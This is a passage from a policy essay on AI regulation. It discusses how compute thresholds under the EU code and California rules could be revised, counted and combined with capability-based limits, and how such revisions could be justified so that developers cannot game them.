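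Stating a reason for each revision makes it easier to tell drift from a justified change, particularly if the reason is specific enough to check. "Technology has advanced" is too vague, since it could justify either raising or lowering a threshold. A useful explanation would specify whether the threshold is meant to hold capability, workload or distance from the frontier steady, and include the measurements behind the change. California's rule on company frameworks and the EU code already require reasons, but a company can meet either requirement with a vague reason unless regulators or critics press for more.

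Regulators could also publish how many models the old and new thresholds cover, as weather services publish both fixed and updated climate normals. On Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would reduce the number of models covered by the end of 2028 from 165 to 81. A list of the models that would no longer be covered, with their results on tests of dangerous capabilities, would be more informative than the count, because it would show whether a few are dangerous even if most are harmless.

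The power to raise or lower compute thresholds is of little use if regulators hear arguments only for raising them. Companies have an interest in higher thresholds, and few people lobby for lower ones. A regulator could correct for this by adapting Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. Anyone who proposes raising a threshold because of technical progress would also have to explain why the same progress doesn't justify lowering it.

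A regulator can also loosen a threshold without changing the number, by changing what counts towards it. If developers may leave out the compute they used to train a teacher model, some models will immediately fall below the threshold. Casper and colleagues would count nearly all the compute a developer uses for a model, except what is used purely to reduce risks to society, and require an itemised report that an auditor could check. They would also add a separate threshold for cost, because a developer could keep its compute down by paying people to write training data. These rules would make the thresholds harder to game, but they would also add paperwork and risk exposing trade secrets.

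Fixed and rolling thresholds can work together. Regulators could keep 10^25 FLOP as the threshold above which developers must notify them and report test results, and use a second threshold that rises with the frontier to decide which models to examine first. This would keep their workload manageable while still showing them how capable the models below the second threshold had become. They would also need a limit on the total increase, as in American nuclear regulation, because a notification rule records rising capability but doesn't stop it. For example, they could apply the full rules to any model whose dangerous capabilities exceed those of the best models of 2023, however little compute it used. The Commission could do this through its power to designate models below the compute threshold, if it tests enough of them to know which qualify.
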